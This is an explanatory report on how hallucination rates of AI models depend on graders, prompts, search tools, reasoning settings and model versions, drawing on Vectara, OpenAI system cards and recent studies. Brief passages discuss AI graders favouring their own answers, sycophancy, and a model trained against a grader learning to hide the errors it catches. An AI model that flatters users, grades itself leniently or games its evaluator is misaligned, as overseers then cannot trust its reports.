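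Agreement is harder to judge when one thing has several names. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026). Two of the benchmarks ask a model to name the group behind an attack. One offers a strict rule that accepts only the exact name and a lenient rule that also accepts aliases, such as APT28 and Fancy Bear. The other has only a strict rule. A single model's scores on these tasks differed by as much as 70 percentage points.

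Some evaluators grade answers by matching text with a fixed rule instead of using a model, and the choice of rule can determine the score. Berriche and colleagues found that Primus-Merged, a cybersecurity model, scored 0.3% when its response had to match the reference exactly and 80.0% when it only had to begin with the right answer. In another test, Google's Gemma 4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were right. It scored 100% because the benchmark excluded unreadable answers, but it would have scored 0.2% if they had counted as failures.

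These are accuracy scores, but hallucination rates have the same weakness. Counting unreadable responses as wrong records formatting faults as hallucinations, while counting them as abstentions leaves out any false statements they contain.

### Checking a long answer claim by claim

A biography or an explanation has no single reference answer, so the grader has to find the factual claims and check each one. For the GPT-5 card, OpenAI did this with prompts from two public benchmarks. LongFact consists of questions, written by a language model, that ask for detailed answers about a specific thing, such as a person or place, or about a broad concept. FActScore asks for biographies of notable people. OpenAI used its own o3 model as the grader:

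1. o3 reads the response and lists all the factual claims that are relevant to the prompt.
2. OpenAI groups the claims into batches of ten and gives each batch to an instance of o3, together with the original prompt and the full response.
3. That instance searches the web and marks each claim as true, false or unsure.
4. OpenAI reports the share of claims that are wrong, which is a claim-level rate.

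The rate depends on how finely o3 divides the text into claims. Suppose a response states that Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1904. She actually won it in 1903. One claim in four is wrong if the grader lists the birthplace, birth year, prize and prize year separately, but one in two is wrong if it lists one claim about her birth and one about her prize. This matters less if the grader divides every model's answers in the same way, but models write differently, and the grader may divide dense sentences differently from plain ones.

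The list can also be incomplete. If o3 misses a false claim or classifies it as irrelevant to the prompt, the claim goes unchecked and the response looks more truthful than it is.

The rate also depends on how the evaluator counts claims marked "unsure". If a grader marks 90 claims true, 4 false and 6 unsure, the rate is 4% when unsure claims count as acceptable, 4.3% when the evaluator leaves them out, and 10% when they count as errors. This choice matters most for obscure subjects, on which models hallucinate most, because claims about them are harder to confirm online.

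### Comparing a summary with its source

In a grounded test, the grader needs no outside knowledge because the source text contains everything a faithful summary may state. The software company Vectara runs a well-known leaderboard of this kind. Vectara describes the procedure as follows:

1. A model receives an article and an instruction to summarize it using only the information it contains.
2. A classifier called HHEM, which Vectara trained to detect hallucinations, compares the summary with the article and gives it a score from 0 to 1.
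3. Vectara counts every summary that scores below 0.5 as hallucinated and divides the total by the number of articles the model summarized.

The rate is response-level because HHEM passes or fails each summary as a whole. Refusals don't count against a model, so Vectara also publishes the share of articles each model summarized.

#### When Vectara changed its documents

The original leaderboard used about 1,000 short documents, mostly news articles. As models improved, their scores bunched at the top, so Vectara replaced the documents with more than 7,700 articles, some of them far longer, on subjects including law, medicine and finance. About half are technically complex, such as an extract from a chip manual. Vectara also changed the prompt, which now limits a summary to 20% of the article's length.

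The rates rose sharply on the new documents. The August 2025 edition of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, which used the old ones, lists rates of 1.4% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting and 2.4% for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. On the new documents, Vectara found that both models exceeded 10%. But the rate for Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rose only from 2.9% to 3.3%, which moved it from slightly behind gpt-oss-120b to first place on the leaderboard.

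Vectara found higher hallucination rates on its longer and more complex articles. The models may well be less faithful to long, technical texts, but such texts are probably also harder for the classifier, HHEM. If HHEM misses a supporting sentence on page 30 of a manual, it will flag a faithful summary. Only a human check of summaries of both long and short articles could show how much of the increase comes from the classifier.

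#### When Vectara changed its grader

Vectara replaced an earlier grader with HHEM-2.1 before the change of documents. The table compares figures from Vectara's *HHEM Flash Update*, which predates the new grader, with those in the August 2025 leaderboard.

| Model | Rate before HHEM-2.1 | Rate with HHEM-2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.1% |
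| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5.3% | 6.6% |

In the earlier post, Vectara noted that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash had worse rates than their slower counterparts, and reasoned that models built for speed and low cost would naturally lose some ability. With the new grader, both fast models had better rates than their slower counterparts, so that explanation no longer applied. Vectara may also have tested slightly different versions of the models each time, so the grader might not account for the whole change.

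An example in Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* announcement shows the reason for the upgrade. The source is a short text about the film *Boyhood* that doesn't name its director or writers. The summary names Richard Linklater as director and Linklater and Vanessa Taylor as writers. The original open version of HHEM scored this summary at 0.98, almost perfectly faithful, while HHEM-2.1 scored it at 0.26, which counts as a hallucination. The original version could also process only 512 tokens (a few hundred words), so it could not read all of a longer document.

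It is less clear which version of HHEM-2.1 produced the newer figures. The Vectara leaderboard names the commercial version, but *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), a paper partly by Vectara staff, names the open one. Anyone can download the open version, so which one was used affects whether an outsider can rerun the test exactly.

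#### How well the graders match human judgment

Tamber and colleagues tested HHEM and other graders against human labels. The hardest dataset they used, FaithBench, contains ten models' summaries of each of 75 articles. Its creators picked articles on which automatic graders often disagreed.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hallucinated summaries that a grader flags and the share of faithful summaries that it passes. Random guessing gives 50%. The open version of HHEM-2.1 scored 52.6% on FaithBench and between 64% and 77% on three other datasets. Together with a second published score, the FaithBench figure implies that HHEM caught fewer than one in ten of the clear hallucinations there. FaithBench is an unusually harsh test because its creators used HHEM itself to find the difficult articles. When Tamber and colleagues split the same summaries into single claims and had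 HHEM check each one, its balanced accuracy rose to 66.7%, but the same change lowered it on two of the three other datasets.

Human graders also have to choose what to count as a hallucination. FaithBench's annotators separated "unwanted" hallucinations from "benign" ones, which are not in the article but are supported by general knowledge. Linklater did direct *Boyhood*, so that part of the summary above might be benign. Of the 750 summaries, 396 (53%) have unwanted hallucinations. Also counting the 84 benign cases and the 67 that annotators found questionable raises the rate to 73%.

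Tamber and colleagues also compared rankings of ten models, which form 45 pairs. Vectara's leaderboard ordered 16 of those pairs differently from the human labels. The leaderboard covers many more articles than FaithBench, so some of this disagreement may come from the difference in articles. The same team's new grader, FaithJudge, ordered six pairs differently from the human labels. FaithJudge is a language model that is given people's labels for other summaries of the same article before it grades a new one. Those labels help, but the method works only for articles that people have already annotated.

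### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Two numbers describe a grader's reliability. Its sensitivity is the share of real hallucinations that it flags. Its false-alarm rate is the share of sound answers that it flags by mistake. Together they determine the rate an evaluator will measure:

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Suppose a grader catches 90% of hallucinations and has a false-alarm rate of 2%. An old model with a true rate of 5% will have a measured rate of 6.4%, with 4.5 points from real hallucinations and 1.9 from false alarms. A new model with a true rate of 1% will have a measured rate of 2.9%, with 0.9 points from real hallucinations and 2.0 from false alarms, so about two-thirds of its apparent hallucinations are grading mistakes. The new model hallucinates a fifth as often as the old one, but its measured rate is almost half as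 high.

An evaluator who knows both numbers can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

For the old model this gives (6.4 − 2) / (90 − 2), or 5%, and for the new one (2.88 − 2) / (90 − 2), or 1%. But the correction is only as accurate as the estimate of the false-alarm rate. The next table keeps the two measured rates and the 90% sensitivity the same and varies the assumed false-alarm rate.

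| Assumed false-alarm rate | Estimated true rate, old model | Estimated true rate, new model | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.1% | 3.2% | 2.2 times |
| 1% | 6.1% | 2.1% | 2.9 times |
| 2% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 5 times |
| 2.5% | 4.5% | 0.4% | 10 times |

At an assumed rate of 3%, the new model's estimated true rate would be below zero, which is impossible. The grader's sensitivity matters much less for this comparison. If the grader is equally sensitive to both models' errors, its sensitivity changes both estimates in the same proportion and leaves their ratio unchanged.

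People must check about 3,000 sound claims to estimate a 2% false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point. That is a lot of work, but developers need this precision if they publish differences of a few points at low rates.

A grader can also overstate low rates and understate high ones. On FaithBench, FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations (81%) and 27 of the 203 faithful ones, a false-alarm rate of 13%. It therefore put the overall hallucination rate at 58%, when the true rate was 66%. With the same error rates, a model whose true rate was 5% would score about 17%, and one whose true rate was 1% would score about 14%. FaithBench's articles are hard to grade, so the false-alarm rate is probably lower on ordinary ones. That difference is also a reason not to use the error rate from one test to correct the results of another.

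A low measured rate means the grader raised few false alarms. A grader that wrongly flagged 2% of faithful summaries could hardly give any model a rate below 2%. GPT-5's rate on Vectara's old documents was 1.4%, so HHEM raised few false alarms on GPT-5's summaries. But it may have missed many real hallucinations. If it caught half of them and raised no false alarms, the true rate was 2.8%.

Small differences deserve particular caution. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reported that GPT-5's rate on this leaderboard was 0.09 percentage points lower than GPT-4o's. That is a difference of one summary in about 1,000, which a single grading mistake could erase.

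False alarms matter even more when the evaluator counts responses with errors instead of individual false claims. If a grader wrongly flags 2% of true claims, and those mistakes are independent, it will find at least one "error" in 45% of flawless thirty-claim responses. For its production-style prompts, OpenAI counted only responses with major errors, which should reduce this problem because a grader is less likely to mistake a true claim for a major error.

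A grader's sensitivity and false alarm rate may also change over time. Vectara used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 as graders with the same prompt as an earlier study. For both models, precision (the share of flagged answers that are really hallucinated) and recall (another name for sensitivity) had nearly swapped values since that study. Vectara suspects that OpenAI updated the models between the two studies, but it didn't test this explanation, and it was promoting its own classifier as the alternative. Still, anyone who grades with a commercial model that its developer can change faces this risk.

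### What OpenAI's human check establishes

In the GPT-5 card's test on ChatGPT-style prompts, a language model with web access extracted the factual claims from each response and checked them for errors. To validate this grader, OpenAI had people independently judge the extracted claims, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of them. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did, which gave the company confidence in using it.

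An agreement figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many claims each side marked wrong. If only 5% of the claims were false, a useless grader that approved everything would agree with perfect human judges 95% of the time. All three cases in this table give 75% agreement on 100 claims:

| Claims people marked wrong | Claims the grader marked wrong | Marked wrong by both | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
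| 5 | 30 | 5 | 75% |
| 15 | 16 | 3 | 75% |
| 30 | 5 | 5 | 75% |

OpenAI's description of the disagreements best fits the first case, in which the grader finds many errors that people don't. In that case, if the people were right, the true rate is 5% and the grader's false-alarm rate is 26%. If the grader was right, the true rate is 30% and the people missed five-sixths of the errors. The validation's value therefore depends entirely on the inspection that followed it.

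OpenAI's reading is plausible, because checking a claim properly can take a long search, and people get tired or stop at the first source. Human labels in other studies have similar problems. Tamber and colleagues found mistakes in FaithBench's annotations, and its annotators often disagreed about borderline cases. But we can't tell from "tended to" how often the grader was right. If the grader and the human reviewers were correct whenever they agreed, and the grader was right in 80% of their disagreements, it judged 95% of claims correctly. If it was right in only 60% of disagreements, it judged 90% correctly. Even at 95%, it misjudged five claims in every 100, as many as a model with a true hallucination rate of 5% would hallucinate.

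Based on this check, the grader was probably no more lenient than the people OpenAI hired. The check can't reveal false claims that the grader never extracted, because those people saw only the extracted ones. Inspecting the disagreements also can't reveal errors that both the grader and the people missed.

It also gives only one agreement figure, but a comparison between models depends on how well the grader works on each. Suppose two models both have a true rate of 5%, and the grader's false-alarm rate is 2% for both. If the grader catches 90% of the old model's errors but only 60% of the new one's, perhaps because the new errors are subtler, the measured rates are 6.4% and 4.9%. The new model appears to hallucinate 23% less, although its true rate is the same. OpenAI reported a claim-level reduction of 26% for gpt-5-main compared with GPT-4o, so a fault of this kind could produce most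 of that reduction, though there is no evidence that it did.

The 65% reduction for gpt-5-thinking compared with o3 is much harder to attribute to grading error alone. Under the same assumptions, that would require the grader to catch fewer than one in ten of the new model's errors. If the grader was equally reliable for both models, false alarms would have made the measured reduction smaller than the real one. Grading error therefore casts doubt on the exact size of the reported improvement, but gives little reason to think there was none.

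### Whether graders favor their own family

In the LongFact and FActScore tests, o3 graded its own answers and those of its successors. Models can be biased towards their own writing, which researchers call self-preference. Vectara objected to language-model graders for this reason in its HHEM 2.1 announcement, warning of an "echo chamber" when one model judges a similar one.

Self-preference is hard to measure because a model that rates its own answers highly may simply have given better answers. *Composition, Not Conversation* (Teja, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven open vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Each model graded the free-form answers of all eleven, including its own, against a reference. The team then adjusted for how good each model was and how lenient each grader was, which left the extra credit that a model gave itself.

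Self-grading raised every model's score, by 2.6 percentage points on average and by 12.9 points for the smallest. This is worrying because the weakest model gained the most, so self-grading would narrow the gaps that a benchmark is supposed to measure.

The size of the bias probably depends on how much judgment the grading requires. A free-form answer about an image can match the reference partly, or in different words, so the grader's preferences can affect the score. On a multiple-choice question, the grader only has to find the chosen letter, which leaves little room for bias. Teja and colleagues graded only free-form answers, so their results can't confirm this.

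The strength of the grader probably matters too. All eleven vision-language models answered the same questions, so the kind of answer can't explain why the smallest was so much more biased than the average. A weak grader may miss an error in its own answer for the same reason it made the error.

On this reasoning, self-preference should be a minor problem on SimpleQA, where the grader has a short reference answer. It could be a larger problem when a grader decides whether a claim in a long reply is a major error, a minor error or acceptable. Web access should help, since a grader that looks up a claim relies less on its own memory.

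Direct evidence on whether hallucination graders favor themselves is limited but mildly reassuring. Tamber and colleagues had three models act as FaithJudge and rank a set of models that included themselves, and none ranked itself first. OpenAI's o3-mini and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick both put Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash first. Gemini 2.0 Flash put o3-mini first, with 29 hallucinated responses, and itself second, with 31. This rules out only crude favoritism, because a model could overlook several of its own errors and still come second. The judges also had human annotations to guide them, which most graders lack.

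*Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that a judge's self-preference depends partly on the style of the responses and on the data used in its post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model answers. Models from one developer often have both in common, so a grader might favor answers from its developer's other models as well as its own. The study measured the bias by comparing a model's judgments with those of three other models, which have biases of their own, and it did not look at factual errors in particular.

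This bias probably affects the GPT-5 card less than it first appears, because OpenAI compared only its own models on these tests and any preference for OpenAI models would benefit both sides. If o3 graded its own answers most leniently, its measured error rate was too low, and the improvement from o3 to gpt-5-thinking was larger than reported. o3 would be a poor choice of grader for comparing GPT-5 with Claude or Gemini.

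Some evaluators use a panel of graders from different developers. Google's FACTS Grounding, which tests faithfulness to long documents, used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In a human check of 400 conversations, Teja and colleagues found that a majority vote of their eleven judges matched people 96.0% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the best single judge. On FaithBench, however, Tamber and colleagues got 84.0% balanced accuracy from o3-mini alone and about 80% from two panels, one of which included o3-mini. A panel makes favoritism less likely, but its weaker members can outvote the best one.

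Even without favoritism, a developer that also uses its grader in training may teach the new model to avoid the errors that the grader catches and keep the ones it misses. The grader would then catch a smaller share of the new model's errors, but not of other models' errors, so the new model could appear to improve when it hadn't. OpenAI did use automatic scores in training to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them, by rewarding the model for lower scores. Its account of the hallucination tests doesn't mention using those graders in training. Vectara has a similar conflict of interest because its own classifier grades its model Mockingbird-2-Echo, which ranked fifth on the August 2025 leaderboard with a rate of 0.9%. A grader from another organization, which the developer has never used in training, would remove this doubt.

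## How prompts, search tools and model settings change the rate

A model's hallucination rate depends on how the evaluator runs the model, even when the questions and grader stay the same. Adding a sentence to the prompt, providing a search tool or changing the reasoning setting can change the rate by more than a new generation of the model does.

### Permission to say "I don't know"

In the hallucination benchmark *KGHaluBench* (2026), the small open models Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both described the subject of the question correctly 38.8% of the time. But Llama's hallucination rate was 30.0% and Gemma's was 58.7%, because Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma declined fewer than 3%. A line in the prompt can produce a gap this large within a single model.

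*Calling the AI bluff* (2026), a test by Earn Honest Dollar, a marketplace where AI agents buy services from one another, measured how often models invent data that is missing from a web page. It used pairs of pages that differ by one row. One page contains the answer, and the other has only a decoy, such as an old price when the model should report the current one. The 16 models invented 20.2% of the missing values when told to return "null" for absent values and not to guess, and 70.7% without that instruction.

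All 16 models improved with the instruction. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 30 invented values in 36 pages to 6, while Google's Gemma 4 31B went from 26 to 13, so the instruction reversed their order. Each count comes from a single run, and the new order could be chance, but the overall fall is far too large for that. The published rates cover only the pages where the value was missing, so they don't show whether the instruction also made models return "null" for values that were there.

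Encouraging a model to abstain can considerably reduce the number of questions it answers correctly. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction to abstain reduced GPT-4o's hallucination rate to 0%, but the model also declined 10% of the answerable questions. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found a larger loss after adding "Unknown" as an answer option. In one condition, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose "Unknown" 38.6% of the time and its accuracy fell from 76.5% to 54.1%. Its wrong answers fell from 23.5% of all questions to about 7%, so a developer could have reported a hallucination rate more than two-thirds lower without changing the model. If the rest of its answers stayed the same, more than half of its abstentions replaced correct answers.

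In another condition, the extra option lowered the same model's accuracy by less than a point. The study attributes the abstentions to the presence of an extra option, whatever its meaning, which suggests that some abstentions don't reflect doubt.

### A stated penalty for wrong answers

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested the kind of announced penalty that Kalai and colleagues proposed. They gave 11 leading models questions from school mathematics, medical exams and graduate-level science. The prompt allowed "I don't know", stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, and asked the model to maximize its expected score. With a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure.

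The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. When the penalty is 100 points, a model that gets 90% of questions right and 10% wrong loses an average of 9.1 points per question, whereas it would score zero if it declined to answer any of them.

The penalty prompt asks for something different from "do not guess", which had a large effect on web pages. A model can check whether a price is on the page. To respond to a penalty, it has to estimate its own chance of being right, and an overconfident model will answer even when it would lose 100 points for a mistake. Mohamadi and colleagues instead attribute the penalty's weaker effect to training, which has rewarded any answer over none in a way a prompt can't undo. They note that models sometimes recognize their uncertainty while reasoning and answer anyway.

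Their training experiments partly support them. When they built the penalty into the training of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, and raised it from 0 to 10, the model's wrong answers on difficult mathematics problems fell from 11.4% to 2.75%, and its abstentions rose from almost none to 34%. Models can therefore learn to abstain, but the training may also have made this one better at judging its chances of being right, so overconfidence remains a possible cause. If the results also hold for factual recall, announcing a penalty would change how a benchmark ranks models but would hardly change their answers, unless developers also trained for it.

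Many prompts combine a penalty with advice about when to abstain, so it is hard to tell which of the two matters. The design of *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) can separate them. It removes the right option from multiple-choice questions and sets penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 points. One prompt gives only the scoring rule, another also tells the model to abstain when uncertain, and another warns that every option may be wrong.

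### Web search

When a model can search, a test measures both what it remembers and whether it finds a good source and reports it faithfully. Search makes a large difference on short questions with a findable answer. GPT-5-thinking got 55% of SimpleQA right without web access in OpenAI's test and 95.1% with it, according to Fan and colleagues.

Search helps less on their own benchmark, HalluHard, which requires long answers with citations. The table shows hallucination rates on HalluHard with and without each developer's search tool.

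| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Claude's average hallucination rate. GPT-5.2-thinking had a lower average than Claude without search but a higher one with it, so an evaluator could truthfully report either model as the one that hallucinates less. With search, Claude's rate rose by 3.3 points in programming and GPT-5.2-thinking's rose by 2.1 points in law, but differences this small could easily be chance.

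For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also recorded why claims failed. Search reduced the share of Claude's claims with a wrong or nonexistent reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share whose content the cited source didn't support from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2-thinking, reference failures fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but content failures fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Claims with a nonexistent source nearly always fail on content too, so the hallucination rate among claims with a genuine reference is more informative. That rate fell from about 74% to 24% for Claude and from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2-thinking.

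With search, both models found genuine sources for more than nine claims in ten, and the gap between them came from what they wrote about those sources. GPT-5.2-thinking may have done worse partly because it cited more research papers, many of which are PDF files that the models couldn't open from the search results and so couldn't read in full. Claude cited more encyclopedic pages, so its better result doesn't necessarily mean that it handles sources more carefully.

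For the GPT-5 card, OpenAI ran its long-form questions with browsing on and off, and gpt-5-thinking improved on o3 more than fivefold in both settings. Search therefore probably doesn't explain the improvement on those questions, but the similar ratios don't show how much search lowered either model's rate. OpenAI tested ChatGPT-style prompts with browsing on and SimpleQA with it off, so those two results are for different systems.

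A model can be less accurate with a search tool that fails to find the right page than with no tool. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes an experiment in which researchers kept the search tool but removed every document that supported the right answer. The accuracy of MiniMax M2.5, an open model, fell from 44.5% without tools to 8.0% with the depleted search. These figures don't separate false answers from abstentions, but they show that the documents a search can reach matter as much as whether search is on. Documents on the live web change, so a rerun with identical settings may give a different rate a few months later.

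### Reasoning effort

Many models can reason in intermediate steps before they answer, and users can choose how much reasoning the model does. Extra reasoning could help a model detect gaps in its knowledge, but it also tends to produce longer answers with more claims that could be false. Fan and colleagues used their legal questions to measure the effect of extra reasoning without search.

| Model | No reasoning | Low | Medium | High |
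|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.4% | 28.8% | 33.5% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | not tested | 46.2% | 44.7% | 44.8% |

Any amount of reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's hallucination rate in law, while more effort hardly changed Claude's rate. But Claude wrote more at high effort. The sample contained 1,184 of its claims at low effort and 1,454 at high effort, so the number of false or unsupported claims rose from about 547 to 651 even though the rate fell slightly. The true increase may be larger, because the sample included at most five claims per answer.

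Reasoning didn't help in every subject or for every model. GPT-5.2's rate on medical questions was 72.7% without reasoning and 74.0% with it, and DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better overall than its ordinary one. On short questions about obscure facts, reasoning made GPT-5.2 abstain more often, but the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less often with it.

A model's highest setting isn't always its best either. An earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives GPT-6 Astra a net score of 44 on AA-Omniscience at high effort and 43 at "xhigh", the setting above it. That edition's entries for Claude models name a fallback model that can answer in their place, so a score under one model's name may include another model's answers.

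A model's reasoning setting can also change which questions are scored. *HalluWorld* (2026) dropped two of its 529 questions, both about a hacking technique, from GPT-5.5's runs at higher reasoning settings because content rules had blocked the model on them. Omitting two questions hardly matters, but the same practice could distort a test with many questions about security or drugs.

Outsiders sometimes can't use the model setting that produced a published score. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5% on the page announcing Astra. OpenAI then said the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy for Sol.

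The hallucination rates on that page also changed, with Astra's going from 4.2% to 2% and back, and Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Astra's rate was 66% lower than Sol's in one version of the page and 79% lower in the other. A different reasoning level is only one of several possible causes of these changes.

### System prompts, chat products and hosts

A system prompt is text that a developer or evaluator places before the user's question to guide the model's behavior. Evaluators can accidentally give different models different system prompts. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026), a study of when models choose to search, GPT-5 mini received no system prompt, while Grok 4 Fast received one with a stray instruction to extract invoice data. The paper reports both errors but doesn't isolate their effect on the results. Without that disclosure, someone who tried to repeat the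 test using the same prompt for every model wouldn't know they had changed it.

The web-page test shows that a few words of instruction can have a very large effect on hallucination. OpenAI notes in the GPT-5 card that system prompts affect a model's output less than post-training changes do, but that remark concerns flattery.

Testing through a chat product can also change the rate, because the product may switch between models. When GPT-5 launched, ChatGPT used a router to send each message to gpt-5-main or gpt-5-thinking, and smaller versions took over when a user reached the usage limit. On SimpleQA without web access, gpt-5-main was wrong on 47% of all questions and gpt-5-thinking on 40%. A router that sent 70% of the questions to gpt-5-main and the rest to gpt-5-thinking would give a rate of about 45%, and the reverse split would give about 42%. OpenAI keeps training the router, so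 the mix can change while the product's name stays the same.

ChatGPT also has search on by default, while many requests through the programming interface (API) don't use it. If an evaluator finds a higher hallucination rate through the API than a developer reports for the chat product, the lack of search may explain the difference. OpenAI reported no separate rate for gpt-5-thinking-pro, which uses extra computation to make parallel attempts. It didn't repeat its safety tests in that setting because it considered the gpt-5-thinking results a strong proxy.

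The host can also affect the hallucination rate of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Several companies may sell access to the same model, and each can set its own limit on answer length or its own default prompt. A host can also round the parameters to a lower numerical precision to save memory, which slightly changes the probability of each possible next word. When two answers, or a guess and an abstention, are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model gives. The size of the effect depends on the model and the degree of rounding, and an evaluator can measure it by putting the same questions to two hosts with all other settings fixed.

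### Model versions, temperature and repeated runs

Hallucination rates can differ widely between versions of a model that are loosely called by the same name. Fan and colleagues measured average rates of 71.8% for GPT-5 and 58.8% for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released four months later, both without reasoning or search. GPT-5.2's training data also extend almost a year later, so a fact that was obscure in GPT-5's data may be well documented in GPT-5.2's. This can change the rate even when the questions stay the same. Developers can also update a model without changing its name, so a report needs to give the dated version, or at least the date of the test.

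Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of each word. At zero, the model nearly always picks the most probable one. Fan and colleagues found that raising the temperature had almost no effect on hallucination rates. Claude Opus 4.5 had an average rate of 60.0% at temperature 0 and 59.6% at temperature 1, and the open model GLM-4.7 went from 77.1% to 77.5%. They couldn't use one temperature for every model, because OpenAI doesn't let users set it for the GPT models in the study and Google advises against lowering it for Gemini 3.

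Some rates for individual subjects varied more than the averages. GLM-4.7's rate on legal questions was 67.7% at temperature 0, 64.6% at 0.6 and 69.4% at 1. Temperature is unlikely to make the rate fall and then rise, so most of this variation is probably chance. If so, chance could also explain why GPT-5.2 did nearly five points worse in law at medium effort than at low effort.

Repeating a test and averaging the results reduces this kind of noise, but it doesn't make up for a small set of questions. In Earn an Honest Dollar, Gemini 3.8 Flash invented one value in 36 pages when told not to guess, a rate of 2.8% with a 95% confidence interval of 0.5% to 14.2%. More runs on the same 36 pages wouldn't show how often the model invents values on other pages. A developer that runs a test several times also has to say whether it reports the average or the best run.

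### What a report must state for a rerun

Besides the questions and the grading method, an outsider needs the following settings for each model in a comparison:

- **Model:** the dated version, the dates of the test, and any router or fallback model that could have answered instead.
- **Access:** the chat product or the API and, for an open-weight model, the host and the numerical precision.
- **Prompts:** the full system and user prompts, including any wording about abstaining, penalties or citations.
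- **Search and other tools:** which tools the model could use, how many searches it could make, and which sites or files it couldn't open.
- **Reasoning and length:** the reasoning effort and the maximum length of an answer.
- **Sampling:** the temperature, the number of runs and how the evaluator combined them.
- **Missing answers:** how many questions ended in a refusal, an error or a cut-off answer, and whether they stayed in the denominator.

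Even if a developer fully discloses how it ran a test, outsiders can rerun it only while they can still use the same system. If the developer has withdrawn that version, or never offered the reasoning level it tested, outsiders can attempt only a conceptual replication.

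## Whether a reported change between model generations is real

In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its new reasoning model o3 hallucinated about twice as often as the older o1. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) gives hallucination rates of 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for the smaller o4-mini. The rates come from PersonQA, OpenAI's unpublished closed-book test of publicly available facts about people. The software developer Simon Willison could not find further details of the test, and OpenAI's descriptions omit the number of questions.

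OpenAI published two numbers for each model, the share of questions it answered correctly and the hallucination rate. The other columns below are based on the assumption that right answers, wrong answers and abstentions add up to 100%.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong over attempted | Wrong over not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% | 30% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% | 80% |
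| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% | 75% |

The assumption is reasonable because OpenAI reports SimpleQA under the same two headings, and the three shares in SimpleQA's results add up to 100%. A later OpenAI card also defines the hallucination rate on both tests as how often the model answered incorrectly.

From o1 to o3, the hallucination rate doubled as a share of all questions, rose by about two-fifths as a share of attempted questions, and rose by a factor of 2.7 as a share of questions not answered correctly. Accuracy also rose, so with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, o1 would score 31 and o3 would score 26, a much smaller gap than a doubled hallucination rate suggests.

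OpenAI attributed the rise to o3 making more claims overall, which produces more accurate claims as well as more hallucinated ones. This explains the rise only in part. On the assumption above, o3 attempted 92% of the questions and o1 attempted 63%. If o3 had answered that many questions with o1's error rate, it would have been wrong on about 23% of all questions. Answering more often therefore accounts for about 7 points of the 17-point rise, and the other 10 come from o3 being wrong more often when it did answer.

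The questions that o1 declined were probably harder than the ones it answered, which could explain those 10 points even if o3 is no less reliable on the rest. o3 may also have got some questions wrong that o1 got right. OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations by comparing the two models question by question, but it published only totals and concluded that more research was needed to understand the cause.

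On SimpleQA, the same card shows a smaller change in the same direction. Wrong answers rose from 44% of all questions for o1 to 51% for o3, and right answers from 47% to 49%.

### The same model in different cards

OpenAI used PersonQA in earlier cards and again in August 2025. The table shows the results from the *OpenAI o3-mini System Card* (2025), the *OpenAI GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), the April card and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The last two columns depend on the same assumption as before.

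| Card | Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong over attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o1-mini | 19.6% | 27.4% | 53.0% | 58% |
| January 2025 | o3-mini | 21.7% | 14.8% | 63.5% | 41% |
| January 2025 | GPT-4o (see below) | 28.4% | 52.4% | 19.2% | 65% |
| February 2025 | GPT-4o | 28% | 52% | 20% | 65% |
| February 2025 | o1 | 55% | 20% | 25% | 27% |
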